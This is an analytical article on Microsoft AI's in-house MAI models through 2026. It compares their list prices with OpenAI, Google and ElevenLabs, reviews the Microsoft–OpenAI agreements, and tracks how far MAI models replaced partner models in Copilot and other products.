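The table compares the cost of the same three jobs at list prices from around the launch, ignoring free allowances and volume discounts. The Gemini and Imagen prices are those Google published in late March. Where Google charges by the audio token, the costs are based on 25 tokens per second, the rate Google gives for one of its live models. The prices for Google's dynamic batch service, Scribe v2 and ElevenLabs Flash come from undated lists and may date from slightly after April.

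| Job | Service | List price | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of calls | **MAI-Transcribe-1** | $0.36 per hour | $360 |
| 1,000 hours of calls | OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe or Whisper | $0.006 per minute | $360 |
| 1,000 hours of calls | OpenAI GPT-4o mini Transcribe | $0.003 per minute | $180 |
| 1,000 hours of calls | Google Speech-to-Text V2, standard | $0.016 per minute | $960 |
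| 1,000 hours of calls | Google Speech-to-Text, dynamic batch | $0.003 per minute | $180 |
| 1,000 hours of calls | Google Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.50 per 1M audio tokens, $1.50 per 1M text tokens | About $63 |
| 1,000 hours of calls | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | $0.22 per hour | $220 |
| 1,000 hours of calls | Amazon Transcribe | From $0.024 per minute | From $1,440 |
| 1,000 hours of calls | Azure fast transcription | $0.36 per hour | $360 |
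| 1,000 hours of calls | Azure batch transcription | $0.18 per hour | $180 |
| 500,000-character book | **MAI-Voice-1** | $22 per 1M characters | $11 |
| 500,000-character book | OpenAI TTS-1 | $15 per 1M characters | $7.50 |
| 500,000-character book | OpenAI TTS-1 HD | $30 per 1M characters | $15 |
| 500,000-character book | OpenAI GPT-4o mini TTS | About $0.015 per minute | About $9.40 |
| 500,000-character book | Google Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | $10 per 1M audio tokens | About $9.40 |
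| 500,000-character book | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | $20 per 1M audio tokens | About $19 |
| 500,000-character book | ElevenLabs Flash | $50 per 1M characters | $25 |
| 500,000-character book | ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | $120 per 1M characters | $60 |
| 500,000-character book | Azure neural voices | $15 per 1M characters | $7.50 |
| 1,000 square pictures | **MAI-Image-2** | $33 per 1M image tokens | About $35 |
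| 1,000 square pictures | OpenAI GPT Image 1.5, low / medium / high quality | $0.009 / $0.034 / $0.133 each | $9 / $34 / $133 |
| 1,000 square pictures | OpenAI GPT Image 1 mini, medium quality | $0.011 each | $11 |
| 1,000 square pictures | Google Imagen 4 Fast | $0.02 each | $20 |
| 1,000 square pictures | Google Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | $0.039 each | $39 |
| 1,000 square pictures | Google Imagen 4 | $0.04 each | $40 |
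| 1,000 square pictures | Google Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) | $0.067 each | $67 |
| 1,000 square pictures | Google Gemini 3 Pro Image | $0.134 each | $134 |

### Transcription

Microsoft charged $0.36 an hour for MAI-Transcribe-1, the same price its partner OpenAI was already charging for GPT-4o Transcribe and Whisper. Neowin's *OpenAI announces next generation audio models to power voice agents* gave the rate for GPT-4o Transcribe as $0.006 a minute, or $0.36 an hour, at its debut in 2025, and LM Market Cap's *OpenAI Whisper pricing* still listed that rate for both models in late March 2026. OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-4o mini Transcribe, cost half as much.

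MAI-Transcribe-1 also cost the same as Azure's existing fast transcription. Jha (2025), in *how much is the pricing of using the diarization add on feature*, an answer on Microsoft's support forum, gave the price of the existing service as $0.36 an hour, including diarization, which labels the speakers. A customer who switched to MAI-Transcribe-1 would have gained a faster model but lost the speaker labels. Jha also gives $0.36 for Azure's batch service, while CostBench's *Microsoft Speech Services Pricing 2026* gives $0.18. Jha may have merged two services with different prices.

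Whether Microsoft was cheaper than Google depends on the product. MAI-Transcribe-1 cost less than half as much as Google's standard transcription service. But Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing* lists dynamic batch, a service for customers who can wait longer for a transcript, at half of Microsoft's price. Very large customers could also pay less than Microsoft's price on Google's standard service, because a discount plan cut the price of minutes beyond the first two million in a month to as little as $0.0032 each, or about $0.19 an hour.

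Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the likely Google entry in Microsoft's accuracy comparison, was cheaper still, at about a sixth of Microsoft's price. Its cost has to be estimated because it is a general-purpose model that accepts audio. An hour of speech uses about 90,000 audio input tokens and 12,000 text output tokens, which together cost a little over six cents. If Google counted twice as many audio tokens, the total would be about 11 cents.

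Suleyman claimed that Microsoft was the cheapest of the largest cloud companies. For transcription, it was cheaper than Amazon, but his claim holds against Google only if he meant dedicated transcription services at standard speed.

Microsoft compared least favorably with a smaller company, ElevenLabs, whose Scribe v2 made fewer errors in English than MAI-Transcribe-1 and was listed at $0.22 an hour. Key terms and detecting entities such as names cost extra, but Scribe v2 with both was $0.34 an hour, still less than MAI-Transcribe-1, which had neither feature.

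### Speech

MAI-Voice-1 cost 47% more than OpenAI's TTS-1, which *OpenAI TTS cost* listed at $15 per million characters in November 2025. *How to pricing the Azure Speech to Speech service* (2025) gives the same price for Azure's own neural voices. The difference is only $3.50 for one audiobook, but a call center that generates 10 million minutes of speech a year, at 800 characters a minute, would pay $176,000 for MAI-Voice-1 instead of $120,000 for TTS-1.

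MAI-Voice-1 was cheaper than ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2, which *ElevenLabs API pricing explained for developers* lists at $0.12 per 1,000 characters, more than five times Microsoft's price. MAI-Voice-1 also undercut OpenAI's HD voice and Google's Pro model. Microsoft AI's model card calls $22 a "competitive rate" among HD voices, which is a fairer description than the slogan in Suleyman's post.

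The costs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS and the two Gemini models are less certain because they are priced mainly by the audio they produce. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini TTS* lists a price of $12 per million audio tokens, which OpenAI estimates at 1.5 cents a minute. A slow reading therefore costs more than a fast reading of the same text. Pace does not affect a per-character price, but markup can. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing*, for example, counts spaces and nearly all SSML tags as characters.

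### Pictures

Prices per token are a poor guide to the cost of a picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image cost $30 per million image tokens, less than MAI-Image-2, but it used 1,290 tokens for a square picture, so the picture cost more. With GPT Image 1.5, the number of tokens depends on the quality setting, and a high-quality picture costs about 15 times as much as a low-quality one. MAI-Image-2 had no quality setting, and Microsoft documents only the model, prompt, width and height as request parameters. Each request returns one picture, so a designer who wanted four drafts paid for four pictures at full quality.

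MAI-Image-2 was cheaper than the models ranked above it on Arena. Nano Banana 2 cost nearly twice as much, and GPT Image 1.5 at high quality cost almost four times as much. The lower price is a good reason for a shop that needs thousands of acceptable product pictures to choose Microsoft's model.

The argument is weaker for customers who can wait. Google halves the price of Nano Banana 2 for batch requests, to $34 per 1,000 pictures, so these customers could use the higher-ranked model for about the price of MAI-Image-2. Google also sells Imagen 4 Fast for $20 per 1,000 pictures, contrary to the claim that Microsoft was the cheapest of the large cloud companies. On images, Suleyman's post claimed only "competitive price-to-performance", which the evidence supports.

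### Half the GPU cost?

Moneypenny wrote that MAI-Transcribe-1 had "approximately 50% lower GPU cost than leading alternatives" and that this advantage "translates directly into more predictable, scalable pricing". The footnote to the second passage contains only the FLEURS accuracy rankings and no cost figures.

Microsoft did not name the competing models or the GPU, or state how long the recordings were or how many the GPU processed at once, all of which a proper test would include. It is unclear how Microsoft could have measured some of the competitors, since outsiders can't normally see how many GPUs Google or ElevenLabs use for an hour of audio. Microsoft could run Whisper-large-v3 itself, since it is free to download, and may know the running costs of the OpenAI models it hosts. If "leading alternatives" mainly meant Whisper-large-v3, halving the cost would be a modest achievement,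 because OpenAI had already made a much lighter version of Whisper.

Even if the claim is true, it concerns Microsoft's costs, not the customer's bill. The GPU cost of transcribing an hour of audio is:

$$\text{GPU cost} = \frac{\text{cost of running one GPU for an hour}}{\text{hours of audio it transcribes in that time}}$$

In April, Microsoft charged the same price for transcription as OpenAI, so anything it saved on GPUs did not make its model cheaper for customers. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and transcribes 100 hours of audio in that time with Microsoft's model but only 50 with a competitor's. The GPU cost per hour of audio is then three cents for Microsoft and six for the competitor. If both charge $0.36 per hour of audio, the customer saves nothing and Microsoft keeps the extra three cents. The price also has to cover research, staff, other equipment and profit, and companies often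 base it on what others charge.

#### Four times as efficient, 41% cheaper

MAI-Image-2e shows the gap between cost and price more clearly. Its fourfold gain in efficiency would cut the GPU cost of each picture by 75%, but Microsoft AI lowered the price of image tokens by only 41%, from $33 to $19.50 per million.

The cost calculator in Ganguly's tutorial mistakenly treats MAI-Image-2e as four times cheaper because it is four times as efficient. It estimates that 100,000 pictures would cost about $910, including prompts. At Microsoft's actual price, they would cost about $2,100, more than twice as much.

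### Why "best price-performance" is a narrower claim

Suleyman claimed that MAI-Transcribe-1 had "the best price-performance of any large cloud provider". OpenAI and ElevenLabs are not large cloud providers, so OpenAI's equal price and the lower price of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 do not contradict the claim. A model can also have the best price-performance while costing more than its competitors if it performs sufficiently better.

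Whether MAI-Transcribe-1's greater accuracy is worth its higher price depends on the customer. It made about 36 fewer errors per hour of English speech than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and cost about 30 cents more. If an employee paid $20 an hour needs five seconds to correct each error, those 36 errors cost $1 to fix, so Microsoft's model is cheaper overall. A company that only wants to search its old calls for a product name would be better off with Google's model, because it wouldn't correct the errors.

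Google's most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about as accurate as Microsoft's in English. Calculated the same way as for Flash-Lite, its cost would have been about $0.32 per hour of audio, excluding reasoning tokens, which Google bills as output. About 3,000 reasoning tokens per hour of audio would have made it more expensive than MAI-Transcribe-1. Microsoft's claim is therefore plausible for customers who need high accuracy, but Microsoft published no calculation to support it.

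### Prices from April to December

Microsoft's later prices went in different directions. The picture costs below use the reseller's count of 1,024 tokens and leave out prompts.

| Model | List price | Cost of the same job |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | $0.10 per hour | $100 |
| MAI-Voice-2.1 | $22 per 1M characters | $11 |
| MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash | $15 per 1M characters | $7.50 |
| MAI-Image-2e | $19.50 per 1M image tokens | $20 |
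| MAI-Image-2.5 | $47 per 1M image tokens | $48 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 Flash | $19.50 per 1M image tokens | $20 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | $38 per 1M image tokens | $39 |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | $34 per 1M image tokens | $35 |
| MAI-Image-2.7 Flash | $10 per 1M image tokens | $10 |

#### Transcription at ten cents an hour

The September price for MAI-Transcribe-2 was 72% below the April price for MAI-Transcribe-1. OpenAI's transcription had also become cheaper, but by less. OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* gives a price of $0.0045 a minute, or $0.27 an hour, for the newer model, so Microsoft is now clearly cheaper than OpenAI for transcription.

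Microsoft AI went further and called ten cents an hour "the best price on the market". Soniox, a smaller speech company, also charges $0.10 an hour for recorded files, with diarization included, so Microsoft is at best tied for the lowest price. Google's general-purpose models probably still cost less. At the prices Google listed in August, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would transcribe an hour of speech for about six cents, before any charge for reasoning.

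Microsoft AI attributed the low price to the model's speed and throughput, but also described it as a limited-time offer until the end of 2026, which suggests it is partly a promotion. The announcement did not include the price from January 2027. If it went back to $0.36, MAI-Transcribe-2 would cost a third more than OpenAI's model.

#### Voices and pictures

Microsoft AI still charges $22 per million characters for its best voice, now MAI-Voice-2.1, as it did in April. The faster Flash version costs $15, the same as OpenAI's TTS-1 did before the launch. A later ElevenLabs price list shows cuts to $80 for Multilingual v2 and $40 for ElevenLabs' own Flash, so even its cheaper voice costs nearly twice as much as MAI-Voice-2.1. Soniox's price is again close to Microsoft's, at about $0.70 per hour of speech, or a little over $7 for the audiobook.

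Microsoft AI raised its image price to $47 per million tokens with MAI-Image-2.5, which could also edit photographs. CloudPrice's *MAI Image 2.5* lists the next two versions at $38 and $34, so the newest model costs almost the same as MAI-Image-2 did. It also makes much better pictures.

OpenAI charges slightly less per image token. Later in April, Microsoft began selling OpenAI's GPT-image-2 on Foundry at $30 per million image tokens, $3 less than its own model, and OpenAI charged $30 for its newest image models in November. The price of each image also depends on how many tokens it uses, so OpenAI's images are not necessarily cheaper.

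Microsoft's low-end image model is now cheaper than Google's. According to invideo's *AI Image Model Pricing* (2026), Google withdrew Imagen 4 Fast on 17 August and named the original Nano Banana as its replacement, at almost twice the price. MAI-Image-2.7 Flash costs about a quarter as much as that replacement. Smaller companies charge even less. In August, for example, Luma sold images from Photon Flash, a 2024 model, for $4 per 1,000.

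## Why did Microsoft build its own models while still relying on OpenAI?

Microsoft wanted models that it owned and could run cheaply, but it had no reason to stop using OpenAI's models, which it has rights to until 2032. An October 2025 agreement between the two companies freed Microsoft to pursue the most advanced AI on its own, and an April 2026 amendment made its rights to OpenAI's models non-exclusive. By December 2026, Microsoft was using its own models for a growing number of narrow tasks but still relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for the hardest work.

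### An exclusive partnership with limits

In July 2019, Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion (Microsoft, 2019). The companies agreed to build supercomputers together on Azure, OpenAI agreed to move its services there, and Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for turning new technology into products. Microsoft invested again in 2021, and in January 2023 it announced a third investment, worth billions of dollars over several years (Microsoft, 2023). Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and developer services, and Microsoft would put OpenAI's models into its own consumer and business products. Microsoft's investment totals $13 billion, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft unveils seven homegrown AI models in bid for long-term self-sufficiency*.

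The contract also restricted Microsoft's own research, though neither announcement mentioned this. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that it barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at most mental tasks. It also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. The ban was reportedly due to last until 2030 (The Decoder, *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*).

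AGI also mattered to the contract because some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI reached it. A great deal of money therefore depended on how AGI was defined. In his history of the clause, Willison cites documents that tied AGI to OpenAI's ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, whether a system counted as AGI would depend on its profitability rather than its intelligence.

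### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement that let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, valued at about $135 billion, in OpenAI's restructured business. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

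A few months later, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that nothing in their relationship had changed, including Microsoft's exclusive license. The exclusivity ended soon afterwards under an amended agreement, which Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, 25 days after the launch of the three MAI models.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
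|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API access on Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
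| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | Not mentioned | Ended |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Allowed, with limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |

The companies did not publish the percentage or the cap, but Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives OpenAI's share as 20%. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the amendment as a trade in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer having to share revenue from the OpenAI products it resold. Microsoft's income from OpenAI also became somewhat more predictable, because it no longer depended on when a panel decided that AGI had arrived.

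Microsoft had released MAI-Voice-1 and the text model MAI-1-preview two months before the October agreement, while the old restrictions still applied. VentureBeat's statement that the agreement made the April models possible is therefore only partly true. A small speech model was presumably well below the cap on computing power. The agreement mattered more for large language models. Suleyman told VentureBeat that Microsoft had since been assembling the computing power, staff and data to pursue superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

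The April amendment gave Microsoft more reason to keep building its own models, because Amazon could now sell the same OpenAI models that had drawn customers to Azure. But it cannot explain the launch either, since the MAI models already existed.

### Building the team

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI lab, and later the startup Inflection. He joined Microsoft in March 2024 with several Inflection researchers, including Karén Simonyan. At first, he worked mainly on products. Microsoft put him in charge of Copilot but left overall AI strategy and partnerships with Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer (Microsoft, 2024).

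Microsoft was soon developing its own models as well. Fortune's *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's* (2025) reported in March that a family of them had performed about as well as leading competitors' models in internal tests. When Microsoft AI released its first two models that August, Suleyman told Albergotti in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (2025) that a company of Microsoft's size had to have the expertise to build the world's strongest models.

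Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the new agreement with OpenAI. Simonyan became its chief scientist, and Microsoft had already hired researchers for it from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman described the goal as advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He predicted in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that the team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, which are as capable as the best available. He told the Wall Street Journal that the license to OpenAI's models gave him time, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Pursues AI Superintelligence Separate from OpenAI*.

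In March 2026, Microsoft relieved Suleyman of day-to-day responsibility for Copilot. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, took over the consumer and business versions, and Suleyman wrote in a memo that he would put all his energy into superintelligence. The three models launched only weeks later, so most of the work on them predated this change. By late August, Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, was leading the Superintelligence team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). Suleyman, who had led the team at first, remained chief executive of Microsoft AI.

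### The reasons Suleyman gave

The main reason Suleyman gave in April was self-sufficiency. He told VentureBeat that Microsoft should be completely independent and able to supply leading models of its own "if Microsoft ever needs it." He also stressed that the partnership with OpenAI would continue until at least 2032, and described a two-to-four-year plan to build up the necessary computing power.

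The insurance is useful because Microsoft's partners also have ties to other companies. GeekWire noted that Anthropic, in which Microsoft planned to invest up to $5 billion, also had Google and Amazon as backers, and that OpenAI was growing closer to Amazon. In July, Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that a business could lose access to any model through a security incident, a disagreement or a geopolitical shift. He wanted every model in a product to be replaceable.

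Cost was a second reason. In his March memo, Suleyman promised savings in the cost of goods sold, which for an AI product includes the computing power used to answer each request. Microsoft's shares had also just had their worst quarter since the 2008 financial crisis, according to VentureBeat, partly because investors had doubts about its spending on AI.

How much Microsoft saves by using its own models depends on which partner's model they replace. *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on reporting by The Information, states that Microsoft can use OpenAI's models in Copilot at no extra charge, so replacing one saves computing power but no license fee. Replacing Anthropic's Claude also saves the fee, and Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year.

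Owning a model also gives Microsoft more control over how it is trained and designed. Engineers can train it for one product, make it small enough for older chips and adapt it to Microsoft's Maia 200 chip. Suleyman said in his June keynote, transcribed in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), that MAI models delivered 1.4 times as much performance per watt on that chip. In the April interview, he also presented clean training data as an advantage, but that claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's use of images from the open web.

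Suleyman was proud of how few people had built the models. The image team had fewer than ten members, about the same as the audio team. VentureBeat took this as a sign that Microsoft could develop models much more cheaply than its competitors. But the count presumably leaves out the people who ran the data centers, collected web pages, tested safety and connected the models to Azure, so we can't infer much about the total cost from it.

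### Was it just cost-cutting?

A skeptic could describe the April launch as cost reduction presented as superintelligence work. The Superintelligence team's first products for developers were only models for transcription and for generating speech and images. Suleyman himself made the savings central to the plan in his memo. Goldman and Kahn had already said the superintelligence label was, for now, "better marketing than science," and noted that other companies were using it too.

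Suleyman said the specialized models were only the beginning. When VentureBeat asked whether Microsoft would build a language model to compete with GPT, he said the company would deliver leading models of every kind. In July, he wrote that the benefit of building its own models was "not only cost" but also resilience.

Both accounts fit the facts. Lower costs can free chips and money for training a larger model, though they do not in themselves make a model more intelligent. In April, the savings were already useful, but Microsoft had not yet delivered the frontier language model it had promised.

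Suleyman also told VentureBeat that Microsoft was now "a top three lab just under OpenAI and Gemini". That was roughly true of image generation, where Microsoft's model family ranked third on Arena. If he meant AI in general, he left out Anthropic, whose language models Microsoft was paying to use because Microsoft's own could not yet replace them.

### Why begin with speech and images?

A speech or image model performs one kind of task, so engineers who change a transcription model, for example, can rerun it on the same recordings to see whether it makes fewer errors. A leading language model has to write code, solve math problems, summarize contracts and refuse dangerous requests, and training that improves one of these abilities can weaken another.

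Specialized models also need much less computing power than large language models. MAI-Image-2 has at most 50 billion parameters, not counting its token tables. MAI-Base-2, the large language model Microsoft trained later in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, though it uses only 80 billion at a time. Small companies such as ElevenLabs can compete in speech because specialized models need less computing power.

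Specialized models are also easier to replace. Teams needs a transcript, and the rest of the software works much the same whichever model wrote it. But developers spend months adjusting their instructions and software to a language model's behavior. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, warned in a remark Parekh quotes that relying on one company's model for too long would "bake in too much dependence on that model's behaviors".

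Success with speech models was therefore weak evidence that Microsoft could match OpenAI's language models. VentureBeat made the same point at the launch, writing that Suleyman had no record at Microsoft of solving the hardest problem in AI.

### The first reasoning model

Microsoft AI announced seven models on 2 June 2026. Five were new image, voice and transcription models. The other two were MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, and MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small model for programmers. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which helps most with mathematics and code.

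MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 35 billion active parameters, which makes it medium-sized by current standards. Microsoft AI reported that it scored 97% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering tasks. Suleyman said the SWE-Bench Pro score was close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

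Microsoft compared MAI-Thinking-1 with older or cheaper Anthropic models. It compared coding performance with Claude Opus 4.6, although GeekWire pointed out that Foundry already offered Opus 4.8. In blind tests of general quality, it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model than Opus. Suleyman said the raters preferred Microsoft's model, while GeekWire described the result as even. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, combined the two comparisons and incorrectly reported that MAI-Thinking-1 had matched Opus 4.6 at coding in blind tests.

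MAI-Code-1-Flash may have been more useful at first than MAI-Thinking-1, which was available only in a private preview. MAI-Code-1-Flash scored 51% on SWE-Bench Pro with only 5 billion parameters, and Microsoft began giving it to about 10% of individual users of its code editor, Visual Studio Code.

Microsoft also introduced Frontier Tuning, which lets a company adapt a MAI model to its own work. The model is trained in a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace where software scores each attempt and training makes successful behavior more likely. Microsoft had used the method on Excel tasks and said the resulting model was comparable to GPT-5.4 and up to ten times as efficient. According to a footnote, the tenfold figure is a projection based on OpenAI's public prices. Microsoft does not pay those prices for the models it runs in Copilot, so its own savings could differ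 considerably.

### Replacing partners' models in Microsoft's products

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun using MAI models for some requests previously sent to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. According to Wheatley's summary of the report, these were tens of thousands of prompts in programs such as Excel and Outlook, a small fraction of the many millions that Copilot handles each week. Stan (2026) wrote in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most Copilot traffic. Microsoft chose its own models where they cost less or where a customer's data had to stay in a particular region.

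Nadella called early results in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook promising and said Copilot Chat and PowerPoint would be next, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. Suleyman published more details on 29 July.

| Product | MAI model | Result that Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Developers accepted its code 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
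| Excel | MAI-Code-1-Flash with extra training | Comparable to GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | GPU costs up to 84% lower than with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 |
| OneDrive | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Users saved edited pictures 26% more often |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | GPU costs up to 89% lower |
| Dragon Copilot (notes for doctors) | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Half as many errors in transcription and language identification |

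These figures come from real products, so they are more relevant to Microsoft's costs than benchmark scores are. But "up to" means they include best cases, and Suleyman did not name the earlier voice model in the contact center or the earlier transcription model in Dragon Copilot. Either could have been Microsoft's own, in which case replacing it did not reduce the company's dependence on partners. Suleyman also wrote that the new transcription model served Dragon Copilot in 58 languages, 15 more than its model card lists, so another system may handle some of them.

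The table lists the tasks where replacement was easiest. Most are narrow and frequent, and the Excel result covers only the most common requests. A small model can learn such tasks well and run on older chips, which leaves the newest chips free for larger models.

#### Sending the hard tasks to OpenAI

Microsoft's security software, MDASH, splits work between Microsoft's and OpenAI's models. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a Microsoft security model released in July, handles up to 90% of tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handles the rest, which are exceptionally hard. Suleyman reported that the combination beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, at half the cost.

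Suppose a task costs 10 cents with the large model and 1 cent with the small one. A thousand tasks would cost $100 with the large model alone. If the small model handled 900 of them, the total would fall to $19, with $9 for the small model and $10 for the large one. Microsoft would save 81%, but it would still need a partner for the 100 hardest tasks, which would account for more than half of the remaining cost.

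### Did MAI-Base-2 beat OpenAI's model?

On 15 October 2026, Microsoft AI announced that it had finished the first stage of training for MAI-Base-2, a much larger language model. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*, reports that training took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, those 14.6 million or so chip-hours would cost about $44 million, excluding experiments, data and staff.

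Suleyman reportedly told employees that MAI-Base-2 was better than the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had needed about a quarter of the computing power. The comparison used private tests of how well each model predicts patterns. Developers usually measure this on text that the model has not seen in training, with a formula such as:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

The model reads a text of *N* tokens and, at each position, gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss *L* is better. If one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.4, their losses at that position are about 0.69 and 0.92. The comparison needs care because two models may divide the same text into different tokens.

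Microsoft was in a good position to run such a test because its license covers the weights (the learned parameters) of OpenAI's models. This would be harder for outsiders, and Microsoft published no benchmark results that they could check.

Even an accurate result would not mean Microsoft had a better product than GPT-5.6. MAI-Base-2 had only finished pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It still needed post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. A lead in prediction can shrink or disappear at that stage. Ehsan also warned that OpenAI could release something better before Microsoft's model was ready.

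Microsoft AI also claimed publicly that MAI-Base-2 needed between a twelfth and a quarter of the pre-training computation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which it called the best openly available base model. If that is right, Microsoft had become very efficient at pre-training within a year of starting its Superintelligence team. It plans to license MAI-Base-2's weights to selected partners but gave no release date or price.

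### The models of November 2026

Microsoft AI announced seven more models on 17 November, including one for security and two for programming. Its main argument was again price, this time for agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision and can use enormous numbers of tokens. Microsoft AI made these comparisons:

- MAI-Cyber-2-Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark, CyberGymE2E, at less than 2% of the cost per task.
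- MAI-Code-2 cost about 40% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and was 98% as good at coding. Compared with Claude Opus 5.5, it cost 5% as much and was 96% as good.
- MAI-Code-2-Flash matched GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 20%.

If Microsoft measured both prices for MAI-Code-2 in the same way, Opus 5.5 would have to cost eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, so the comparison with OpenAI is more demanding. A model with 98% of the quality can also be a poor bargain if the missing 2% is the hard problems programmers most need help with.

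Microsoft AI's site also listed MAI-Realtime-1, a model for live spoken conversation. A voice agent built from the April models had to transcribe the user's speech, send the text to a language model and turn the reply into audio. Microsoft describes MAI-Realtime-1 as a speech-to-speech model, so it may not need all of these steps. The reasoning model on the site was still MAI-Thinking-1.

### How much did Microsoft still use OpenAI in December 2026?

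Microsoft has not published what share of requests each company's models handle. According to the most recent public account, from July, OpenAI and Anthropic models handled most Copilot traffic. MAI models have taken over more tasks since then, but Microsoft has also made its partners' models more prominent.

In October, Parekh wrote that Copilot's "agent mode", which carries out longer tasks in Office, had become the default and ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lamanna had recently shifted more of this work to OpenAI, because its models had caught up with Anthropic's and Microsoft could use them without a fee. Microsoft's own language model had a smaller role, choosing the cheapest model that could do each job well.

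Microsoft AI compared MAI-Code-2 with GPT-6.1 Sol on 17 November. Three days later, Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra had arrived in Copilot. Microsoft also planned to turn on Anthropic's Claude by default in Copilot from 9 December, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026).

Microsoft no longer needed OpenAI for many transcription, voice and image tasks, or for some routine work in Excel and code editors. For long, difficult tasks in Office, it still depended on OpenAI and Anthropic. MAI-Base-2 could change that, but Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models lasts until 2032.
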